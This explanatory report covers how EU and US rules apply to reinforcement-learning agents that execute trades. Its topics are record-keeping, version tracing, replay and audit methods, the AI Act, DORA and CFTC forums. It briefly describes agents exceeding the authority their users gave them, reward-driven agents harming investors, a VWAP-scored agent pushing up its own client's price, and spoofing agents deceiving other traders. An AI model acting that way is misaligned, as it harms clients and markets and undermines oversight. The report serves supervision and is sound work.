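ESMA expects a firm's review to state whether the firm complies with each relevant article of RTS 6. It also wants national authorities to assess how the review deals with AI. Since RTS 6 has no article on AI, a firm could complete every entry and barely mention that its agent learned its behaviour. The entries on staff knowledge (Articles 2 and 3) and testing (Articles 5 to 7) are the natural places to discuss that learning.

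Firms must also record when they made each material change to their trading software, who made it, who approved it and what kind of change it was. An auditor can compare the old and new code of a hand-coded algorithm, but comparing a model before and after retraining might produce a million slightly different numbers. The record would be more useful if it identified the new training data, described any change to the reward and included the test results.

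A supervisor can also demand information directly. Under Article 17(2) of MiFID II, the national authority may require a firm to describe its strategies, trading limits, main controls and tests. According to *Regulatory scrutiny of algorithmic trading systems*, a study published by the UK government, a draft of the directive would have made firms provide much of this at least once a year. The final text leaves the timing to the authority, which may also ask "at any time" for further information about the firm's algorithmic trading and its systems. That seems broad enough to cover a learned policy's weights. The firm must keep records good enough for the authority to monitor its compliance.

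### Which algorithm sent the order

The most detailed order records come from firms that use high-frequency techniques. They must record each order immediately after sending it, in a format with 63 fields, and keep the record for five years. Times must be accurate to a microsecond. ESMA's *Record-keeping obligations of HFT firms* (2017) limits this format to algorithmic trading for the firm's own account in liquid instruments. The broker in the running example trades for a client, so it uses the general format for order records, and its times need only be accurate to a millisecond.

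In the high-frequency format, the field for the algorithm that executed the order applies only to orders that traded, but a spoofing investigation is mostly about orders that didn't. Two other rules help to fill this gap. Article 12 of RTS 6 requires every firm to be able to trace each order to the responsible algorithm. The EU article headed *Identification of the relevant parties* requires trading venues to record the person or algorithm responsible for execution "for all orders".

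An algorithm's code name may not identify its version. The EU's transaction-reporting rules, reproduced in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, require firms to consistently use a unique name for each "set of code or trading strategy". A retrained agent may have the same code and strategy, so a firm could arguably use one name for 250 nightly versions. A supervisor would then see one algorithm whose behaviour changed over the year. The firm can solve this by adding a version number to the name or by keeping its own list of which version was live at each moment.

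Vendors' algorithms can be harder to trace. ESMA (2020) considered a firm that trades through another investment firm's execution algorithm. The first firm reports its own trader or algorithm, and the second reports the code of the algorithm that executed the trade. If the second firm isn't subject to MiFID II, it files no report, and the first firm's report stays the same. The algorithm that chose the child orders may then not appear in any transaction report.

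### Records and examinations in the United States

US brokers must keep a memorandum of each order for three years under SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4. They must also keep a written description of their market access controls until three years after they stop using them. Neither requirement includes a record of the inputs a trading algorithm received or which version was running.

The SEC's main tool for tracking orders is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database of orders in US shares and options. The SEC adopted Rule 613 in 2012 to create it. The rule requires brokers and exchanges to report the origin of each order and any later routing, change, cancellation or trade. The required data identify the customer and every broker that handled the order, but not the algorithm. An analyst can find a suspicious series of cancelled orders in the database but has to ask the broker which program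 sent them.

FINRA's Rule 8210 lets staff demand documents and testimony during an examination or investigation, and a broker that refuses can lose its membership. This gives FINRA good access to whatever the broker has kept, but FINRA can't recover model weights that the broker has overwritten.

CME requires each futures order to carry an operator's identifier and a flag showing whether a person or an automated system entered it. For an automated system, the identifier refers to the person or team in charge. An auditor can use it to find someone to question, but it may not show which agent placed the order, because a team that runs ten agents may use one identifier for all of them.

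### The dispute over source code

In November 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, usually called Regulation AT. It would have required risk controls and testing, and it would have made firms keep their source code and a history of its changes. Because the proposal treated the code like a firm's other records, staff of the CFTC or the Justice Department could have inspected it without a subpoena.

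Trading firms objected strongly to the proposal because source code can be a firm's most valuable secret, and they doubted that the government could keep it safe. They also wanted the agency to have to use a subpoena. If a firm refuses to comply with one, the agency has to ask a court to enforce it, so a judge can hear the firm's objections before the firm hands anything over. Supporters of the proposal replied that investigators need to know what a program was designed to do, and that firms' other records were already open to inspection.

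The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016. To obtain source code, staff would have needed either a subpoena or a "special call", a demand that the commissioners had to approve. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo dissented, arguing that a special call still lacked a subpoena's protections. He became chairman the next year. In June 2020 the CFTC withdrew the whole package, which it had never adopted, and proposed the risk principles for exchanges instead. The CFTC can still subpoena source code in an investigation.

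Investigators would have found out much less from a learned agent's source code than either side assumed. The AFM illustrates a reinforcement-learning trader with a two-line program that reads the state of the market and then takes the best action for that state. A real program is longer, but it would not show how the agent behaves either, because that depends on the weights.

An auditor can still use the code to check the agent's inputs and permitted actions, and to confirm, for example, that the agent can't post sell orders. The training code also contains the reward. In the experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues, reversing one sign in the reward changed the agent's strategy. The training data show which conditions the agent has encountered and how often, such as a spread wider than three cents.

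But an auditor has to run the agent to find out what it does, which requires the weights, the code that prepares the inputs, and compatible software. The 2016 revision of Regulation AT would also have required firms to keep logs of their systems' activity for five years. For a learned agent, those logs might have been more useful than the disputed code.

Firms would probably guard the weights just as closely. A policy with a million weights fits in a file of about four megabytes, and anyone who has it and the input code can run the agent. As a compromise, the supervisor could choose the scenarios and watch the firm run them on the firm's own computers. To check the version, the supervisor can compare the file's hash, a short code that changes if any weight changes, with the one the firm recorded when it approved the agent.

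### The duty to explain

Article 2 of RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms operate, and to stay in continuous contact with people who know the technical details. Article 3 requires risk and compliance staff to have enough knowledge and authority to challenge the traders. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA infers that the algorithms themselves "should be explainable", and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

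This goes beyond the wording of Article 2, which is about what people know. A compliance officer may understand that an agent buys faster when it is behind schedule, or when the order book suggests that the price will rise, even if nobody can explain why it sent a particular order. ESMA doesn't say whether it wants the general explanation or the specific one. Article 2 supports only the general one, so a firm that can provide it probably complies with that article, but may still be in trouble if a supervisor asks about a single order.

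Most of the high-frequency firms the AFM studied in 2022 weren't very concerned that their models were hard to explain. They argued that a supervisor should judge any algorithm by its orders and trades, however it arrives at them. The AFM replied that if an algorithm seems to have caused disorderly trading, the firm should explain the algorithm's behaviour so that others can judge whether it was legitimate.

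The firms' argument works for most controls on individual orders, such as price collars. It fails for market manipulation, where the law may treat two identical orders differently. It also fails after an accident, because a firm that can't explain what happened has little basis for saying it won't happen again.

The AFM suggests that compliance staff should know the basics of machine learning and what it means to use, say, a neural network instead of a linear regression. Most compliance officers could meet this standard with training. US securities rules contain no direct equivalent, although FINRA's 2015 guidance encourages communication between compliance staff and algorithm developers.

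A learned agent's trades are in one way easier to explain than a person's. A firm that kept the right records can run the agent again, while a dealer who bought 700 shares a year ago can only try to remember why.

### Five ways to examine a policy

Suppose that at 2:07 p.m. the agent in the running example orders 700 shares, although an even schedule would buy only 392 in that minute. It has bought 110,000 so far, about 10,000 fewer than scheduled. The order book imbalance is 0.5, which often comes before a price rise. An auditor can use several methods to understand this order or the agent in general.

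| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying logged inputs | Whether this version would send this order | Whether it behaves well on other inputs |
| Stress scenarios | How the version behaves in the tested conditions | How it behaves in conditions nobody tested |
| Feature attribution | How much each input contributed, compared with a chosen baseline | Whether the order was legitimate |
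| Simpler surrogate model | The agent's usual pattern, in a readable form | The reason for an order that the two models disagree about |
| Formal bounds | A limit that holds for all inputs in a stated range | Anything about inputs outside that range |

**Replay.** The auditor gives the saved version the inputs it received at 2:07 p.m. If it orders 700 shares again, the firm's records are probably right. The auditor can then change the inputs and see what the agent would have done:

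| Shares behind schedule | Order at imbalance 0 | Order at imbalance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 450 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 700 |

The agent bought heavily because it was behind schedule and the price seemed likely to rise. This explanation is good, but it relies on changing each of the two inputs while everything else stays the same. In a real market, the spread might also have been different if the order book had been more balanced.

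If the policy is stochastic and the firm didn't save the random number behind the choice, the auditor can only calculate how likely the order was. If the log shows an order for 700 shares and the saved policy would choose that size 2% of the time, the order could be a rare choice or a sign that the firm saved the wrong version of the policy. The auditor can't tell which from one order, but if orders that should be rare appear often in the logs, something is wrong with the records.

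**Stress scenarios** can cover conditions that have never occurred. If the agent breaks no limit in 3,000 independent scenarios, a standard statistical rule lets the auditor be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 3/3,000, or 0.1%, of scenarios drawn in the same way. For a broker with 300 parent orders a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean a failure about every three days. The test also doesn't measure how the agent would behave in a kind of crisis that the scenarios leave out.

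**Feature attribution** divides the size of an unusual order among the inputs that caused it. A common method, based on Shapley values, averages each input's effect over every sequence in which the auditor could add the inputs. If the order is for 700 shares and the baseline is 400, the imbalance adds 50 shares if it comes first and 200 if it comes second, for an average of 125. Being behind schedule adds 100 or 250, for an average of 175. The two averages add up to the extra 300 shares.

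These numbers don't show that half of the 300 shares came from the combination of the two inputs, which separately would have added only 50 and 100. The result also depends on the baseline. If the auditor compares the order with what the agent would have done when equally far behind schedule but with a balanced book, the imbalance accounts for the whole difference of 200 shares. The problem grows with the number of inputs. The AFM notes that order book imbalance might be part of ten combinations with other variables, which makes its effect on trading much less obvious.

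An auditor can fit a **surrogate model**, a simple rule that approximates the agent's decisions. The rule might be to buy 400 shares a minute, 500 when the agent is more than 5,000 shares behind schedule, and 700 when the imbalance is also above 0.4. Compliance staff can read such a rule in a few seconds, so it is a practical way to give them a general understanding of the agent's behavior.

Suppose the rule comes within 50 shares of the agent's order in 97% of logged minutes. The other 3% amounts to about 15 minutes of an order that lasts all day. Those minutes are unlikely to be typical and may well include sudden changes in spread or volume, which a supervisor is most likely to ask about. A firm that uses a surrogate should therefore report where the surrogate disagrees with the agent as well as how often.

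An auditor can calculate **formal bounds**, the highest and lowest output that any input in a range could produce, instead of testing individual inputs. Suppose part of a policy sets the order at 400 shares plus 300 times the imbalance. If the imbalance is between 0 and 1, the order must be between 400 and 700 shares. For a neural network, the auditor calculates such ranges layer by layer, using each layer's output range as the next layer's input range.

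The order is guaranteed to fall within the calculated range, but that range is often too wide to be useful. For example, if another part of the network subtracts 300 times the same imbalance, the two effects cancel out and the order is always 400, but a simple calculation that treats the two parts separately gives a range of 100 to 700. More precise methods exist, but they can take a very long time on large networks.

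An external hard block guarantees a maximum order size just as a formal bound does, with far less work. Formal bounds are more useful for properties that a block can't easily check, such as whether the agent ever buys more because the price has risen. They apply to only one version of the agent, so the auditor has to establish them again after retraining.

Replay is the best place to start an investigation because it tests the firm's records and because the other methods all depend on having the right version of the agent. None of the five methods shows whether the order misled other traders. That requires a simulator in which those traders react to the order.

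### One child order, a year later

Suppose the AFM asks about the 700-share order a year after the agent sent it. The venue's records give the algorithm's name, and the firm's change records give the version that was live. The firm then has to load that version, feed it the same inputs and trace the output through the filter to the order the firm sent. The table lists what the firm must have kept to do this.

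| Record | Does EU law clearly require the broker to keep it? |
|---|---|
| The client's instructions and the parent order | Yes, for five years |
| The child order's price, size and times, and what happened to it | Yes, for five years |
| The name of the algorithm | The broker must be able to trace the order to it |
| The version that was live | Yes, if the broker records each retraining as a material change |
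| That version's weights and input code | Not expressly |
| The inputs the agent received | Not expressly |
| The random number behind a stochastic choice | Not expressly |
| The order the agent proposed before any filter changed it | Not expressly |
| The limits in force | Partly, since ESMA lists changes to risk controls among possible material changes |
| Test results | Yes, in enough detail for the authority to monitor compliance |
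| The training data and the reward | Not expressly |

The inputs are the easiest item to get wrong. A firm needs to save the numbers the agent received, including any errors, rather than rebuild them later from market data bought from the exchange. Suppose the firm's data feed was running half a second late, so that the agent saw an imbalance of 0.5 when the real figure had already fallen to zero. A replay using the exchange's data would produce an order for 500 shares instead of the original 700, and the firm couldn't tell whether it had the wrong version, the wrong inputs or a faulty log.

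Storing an agent's inputs and weights takes too little space to justify not keeping them. If an agent makes 510 decisions a day for a parent order, each using 200 four-byte inputs, that order produces about 400 kilobytes. At 300 orders a day, that is around 31 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Even if the agent made a decision every second, the annual total would be under two terabytes. The weights of 250 nightly versions would add one gigabyte.

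The AFM could argue that a broker must keep these records even if no rule names them. Article 17(2) requires records "sufficient to enable" the AFM to monitor compliance, and the AFM can't check whether an agent behaved as intended if nobody can reconstruct what the agent did. This argument is strong for the weights and the inputs, but weaker for the full training data, which may be very large and aren't needed for a replay. A description of the data, with a way to obtain them again, would probably be enough.

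### The AFM's request for validation reports

On April 1, 2026, the AFM announced that it would request validation reports from a number of investment firms and banks in the third quarter. One of its priorities is AI and machine learning. It expects firms to understand the risks in concrete terms and to ensure that their algorithms are "explainable, auditable, and do not act unintentionally", with clear lines of accountability. Its other priorities are how firms define an algorithm and a material change, and the controls on direct electronic access.

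The request comes as more firms adopt AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *Use of AI by asset managers* (2026) reports on an AFM survey of 323 institutions, including proprietary trading firms, in which 53% already used AI or planned to within a year. That figure covers AI of every kind, so it doesn't show how many firms let a learned policy choose their orders. AFM's *AI op de kapitaalmarkten* (2026), a factsheet in Dutch, says that AI is now used in every phase of trading, including order execution, but describes itself as exploratory.

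The AFM also no longer requires firms to notify it of changes between starting and stopping algorithmic trading on a Dutch venue, which makes the annual report a more important source of news about their agents. Firms may also leave Articles 14 and 18 of RTS 6, on business continuity and IT security, out of the self-assessment, because a separate EU law on digital resilience covers those subjects. For a learned agent, leaving out Article 14 is a drawback, because it also covers stopping an algorithm safely in the middle of an order. That is as much a trading problem as an IT problem, so a firm would be wise to keep reviewing it in the same report as the agent's behaviour.

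By early December 2026, the AFM didn't appear to have published any findings from the reports, so it is unclear how much explanation it will accept or whether it will ask firms to demonstrate a replay. A firm could prepare by choosing 100 of the past year's child orders at random and trying to reconstruct each one. If it succeeds every time, it can be 95% confident that it could reconstruct at least 97% of that year's orders. Any failures would help it find missing records before a supervisor asks for them.

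## Whether laws and guidance on AI add further duties

So far, AI laws and guidance add very little for an execution agent. The EU has a general law on AI, but its stricter duties don't cover algorithmic trading. US regulators apply their existing rules to AI and have written no separate AI rules for trading. EU firms do have extra duties under a digital resilience law, which applies to all their software.

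### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system, which ESMA divides into seven conditions. The most relevant one here is that the system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A TWAP schedule only follows rules that a programmer wrote, so it falls outside the definition, but a trained policy almost certainly falls within it. Freezing the policy doesn't change this, because under the definition a system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

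The Act sorts AI systems into four risk classes:

| Risk class | What the Act does | Does it include an execution agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Bans the system | Almost certainly not |
| High | Imposes strict duties, including an assessment before the system goes on the market | No, algorithmic trading isn't on the list |
| Limited | Requires transparency towards people | Only if the agent interacts directly with people |
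| Minimal | Sets no specific rules | Yes, in most cases |

The ban most relevant to trading covers AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and causes significant harm. A lawyer could try to apply it to a spoofing agent, but many of the traders that spoofing deceives are programs, and Article 12 of MAR fits spoofing much better.

The high-risk list includes some financial uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. ESMA says that AI-based trading is "currently" outside the list and that the list is subject to annual review. However, the Commission can add a use by itself only if the use belongs to an area already on the list and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Disorderly share trading doesn't fit that description easily, so legislators would probably have to amend the Act to add AI-based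 trading.

The transparency duty in Article 50 of the AI Act applies to systems meant to interact directly with people. It does not cover an agent that only sends orders to a matching engine, even if a person placed the order on the other side of the trade. If the broker adds a chat window where the fund manager can ask why buying has slowed, the software must make clear that it is a machine, unless that is obvious. ESMA expects firms to build any duties under the AI Act into the governance arrangements that RTS 6 already requires, so the compliance department should be told about the chat window before clients can use it.

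From February 2025, Article 4 of the Act originally required companies that supply or use AI systems of any risk class to make sure their staff knew enough about AI. In November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments to encourage companies to train their staff. The change would matter little to a trading firm, because RTS 6 already requires staff to understand the firm's algorithms. The Commission also proposed delaying the high-risk duties for the uses on the list from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. This delay would not affect execution agents.

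### Digital resilience

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to investment firms, trading venues and many other financial companies since January 2025. Although it isn't about AI, it may restrict how firms update a learned agent more than the AI Act does. DORA requires most firms to record, test and approve all changes to their computer systems, while RTS 6 refers to material changes. If new weights count as a software change, which seems the natural reading, a broker can't skip these steps by calling a nightly retraining immaterial. The controls can depend on the risk, so a short automatic test may be enough for a small change.

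DORA also requires some of what ESMA only recommends for vendors. A firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the firm monitor and audit the supplier, and the firm must plan how it would stop using the supplier. These rules clearly cover a vendor that runs the agent on its own servers, but they may not cover a one-off purchase of a trained model without updates, because DORA defines technology services as ongoing.

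Firms must report major technology incidents to their authority, and the first report is due within 24 hours of discovery. A failure like Knight's could well qualify. But if an agent works as trained and still trades badly, there may be no incident to report, because no system has failed.

DORA covers most fund managers too. In the running example, the fund manager could train its own agent without being directly bound by RTS 6. DORA would still require it to control changes to the agent and manage its vendors, but would not limit the agent's orders.

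### US guidance

In December 2024, CFTC staff issued an advisory on AI in the markets the agency regulates. They reminded exchanges, clearing houses and registered firms that their existing duties apply whatever technology they use, and gave examples of duties that AI might affect, such as market surveillance and risk management. The advisory created no new duties, so it doesn't require a firm to test its agent if the futures exchange doesn't.

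FINRA took the same position in a June 2024 notice, telling brokers that its rules are technology-neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. FINRA's oversight report for 2026 warns that AI agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them, that their decisions may be hard to trace, and that a badly designed reward may lead them to harm investors or markets. It suggests that firms consider how to track and restrict what agents do, and when to involve a person.

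FINRA's warning about rewards was written mainly for agents built on language models, but it applies closely to execution agents too. Scoring an agent against the day's VWAP gives it an incentive to push up the price the broker's own client pays. The report is guidance, so the binding duty is still to supervise trading properly. However, a broker that ignored the warning would find it harder to argue that its supervision was reasonable.

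The SEC came closest to writing a separate rule. In July 2023, it proposed that brokers and investment advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest when they used predictive technology in their dealings with investors. The proposal was aimed at cases such as a trading app that learns to encourage customers to trade more often because the broker profits from each trade. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025. For brokers, the proposal covered only dealings with individuals investing for personal purposes, so it wouldn't have applied to the broker's agent in the running example, and its withdrawal changed little for institutional execution.

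### The CFTC's forum on autonomous agents

The CFTC may go further. It set up an Innovation Task Force in March 2026, and in September the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public forums, beginning with one on AI and "agentic finance" on October 28. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) describes an agenda with two sessions. The first was on how very advanced AI, which the agency calls "Super Intelligence", might affect derivatives markets, including price formation, risk management and supervision. The second was on which CFTC requirements might apply to agents that carry out transactions for market participants. Most of the announced speakers came from technology and trading companies.

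EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, said the current rules assume regulators can identify each participant and its role in the market. He gave the example of a refrigerator that earns rewards on its owner's cryptocurrency and spends them on groceries. In that case, it is unclear whether the refrigerator's developer has to register, who is responsible for its trades, and how a regulator would find the customer.

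These questions are much easier to answer for the broker's agent, because the broker knows its client and is responsible for the orders. They would be harder if a consumer's agent traded on an exchange without a broker, especially if one company had written the agent and another ran it.

Selig also warned that agents could make unexpected choices when markets shift, and that agents built on similar models might trade alike. The second risk also applies to execution agents. Suppose five brokers rent the same agent from a vendor, and each caps it at 10% of total volume. If bad news leads all five to sell, they could together account for half of all trading while each stays within its cap, and none of them would see this in its own tests.

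The CFTC proposed no rule at the forum, and it doesn't appear to have proposed one on agents by early December. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) noted beforehand that the agenda contained no new rule or policy change. CFTC chair Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. But WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that he has indicated the agency may write rules for AI in trading and financial advice.

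### Formal verification instead of audits

At the first meeting of the CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee, in August 2026, participants discussed formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code is correct, as a different way to make automated trading safer. Lothian (2026), in *CFTC’s New AI Playbook*, reports proposals to move beyond manual audits towards this method. Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* gives a more modest account, in which participants mentioned verifying smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and suggested that progress in formal verification could eventually justify stricter expectations for software reliability.

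"Correct" here means that the code meets a written specification, so the method works best for simple rules. The limit on an order's running total is a good candidate. Let b be the shares already bought, o the shares in open orders, and Q the size of the parent order. The specification is:

b + o ≤ Q

Both b and o start at zero. The check allows a new order for q shares only if b + o + q ≤ Q. When an order trades, shares move from o to b, so b + o stays the same. When the venue confirms a cancellation, o falls. None of these steps can take b + o above Q, so the agent can't buy more than 200,000 shares. The proof covers every possible sequence of orders, including ones that no tester would think of.

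It can also expose subtle mistakes. If the code reduced o as soon as it sent a cancellation, the order could still trade before the cancellation reached the venue, and the total could exceed Q. A proof that included the venue's delay would fail at that step.

Verifying the agent's policy is much harder, because nobody can write "trade well without misleading other traders" as a formula. Even a perfect proof of Knight's new code wouldn't have prevented its loss, because the code worked but a technician had failed to install it on one server. Someone still has to check that the verified program is the one running, that its limits are sensible, and that staff know how to stop it. Formal verification is therefore a promising addition to audits of the checks around an agent, but a poor replacement for audits as a whole.

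### Whether trading needs rules for AI

Tom Sexton, the head of the National Futures Association, argued at the August meeting that regulation should be "technology-agnostic". Lothian reports that he wanted regulators to focus on identifying who is behind an order, not on whether it came from a spreadsheet macro or an advanced AI model. Cooley adds that other participants wanted the CFTC to regulate conduct instead of particular tools. One cited Regulation AT, and the dispute over access to source code, as a warning.

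Past trading accidents support this view. Citigroup's trader mistyped an order, Knight's router ran forgotten code, and the algorithm in the 2010 flash crash followed a fixed percentage of volume. A rule that applied only to AI would have covered none of them, while a good limit on baskets or parent orders works for any software. Special rules for AI would also give firms a reason to design systems that fall just outside the definition of AI.

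Opponents of AI rules also say that they would duplicate existing duties. One way to test this is to suppose that the EU added algorithmic trading to the AI Act's high-risk list:

| High-risk duty | Closest existing duty for an EU trading firm | What it would add for a learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | Limits, monitoring and annual review | Little |
| Check the quality of training data | None specifically on training data | A new duty |
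| Log events automatically | Order records | Possibly a record of the agent's inputs and version |
| Allow human oversight | Real-time monitoring and kill functionality | Little |
| Ensure accuracy and robustness | Testing before launch and after material changes | Little |

Most of these duties would repeat what firms already have to do. The Act also lets financial institutions meet some of its requirements through their existing governance rules. But the duties on training data and logs would help fill gaps, since EU trading law doesn't expressly require a broker to keep what it needs to replay an agent's decision.

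Sexton's principle is also incomplete. A regulator that knows who is behind an order knows whom to penalise after an accident, but not whether the agent was safe to use. And a rule that applies to all software can still work badly for some of it. For example, the duty to review each material change works badly when a firm retrains its agent every night.

The case for new rules starts with the assumption in existing duties that a firm can specify how its algorithm should behave and then test whether it does. For a learned agent, the firm has only a reward, some limits and a sample of test runs, so it could follow every step in RTS 6 in good faith and still not know how the agent it approved would behave.

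Defenders of the existing rules can reply that the most important controls work without anyone predicting what the agent will do. A hard block at 10,000 shares stops an order for 50,000 whether or not anyone expected it. Conventional software surprises people too, as it did at Knight, and a law can't give firms knowledge that nobody has. This is a good answer for limits on price, size and volume, but not for manipulation, where each order can look harmless, or for simultaneous selling by agents at several firms.

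Regulators could fix much of this with rules that don't mention AI. They could require every firm to keep whatever it needs to replay any order, such as a TWAP schedule's settings or a trained policy's weights and inputs. They could also require firms to test whether any algorithm, trained or not, profits from misleading other traders.

Similar agents at different firms are harder to deal with, because a supervisor first has to know which firms use the same model. Each firm chooses its own names for its algorithms, so order records may not show this. In the EU, a supervisor could use the registers required by DORA to find firms that rent software from the same vendor.
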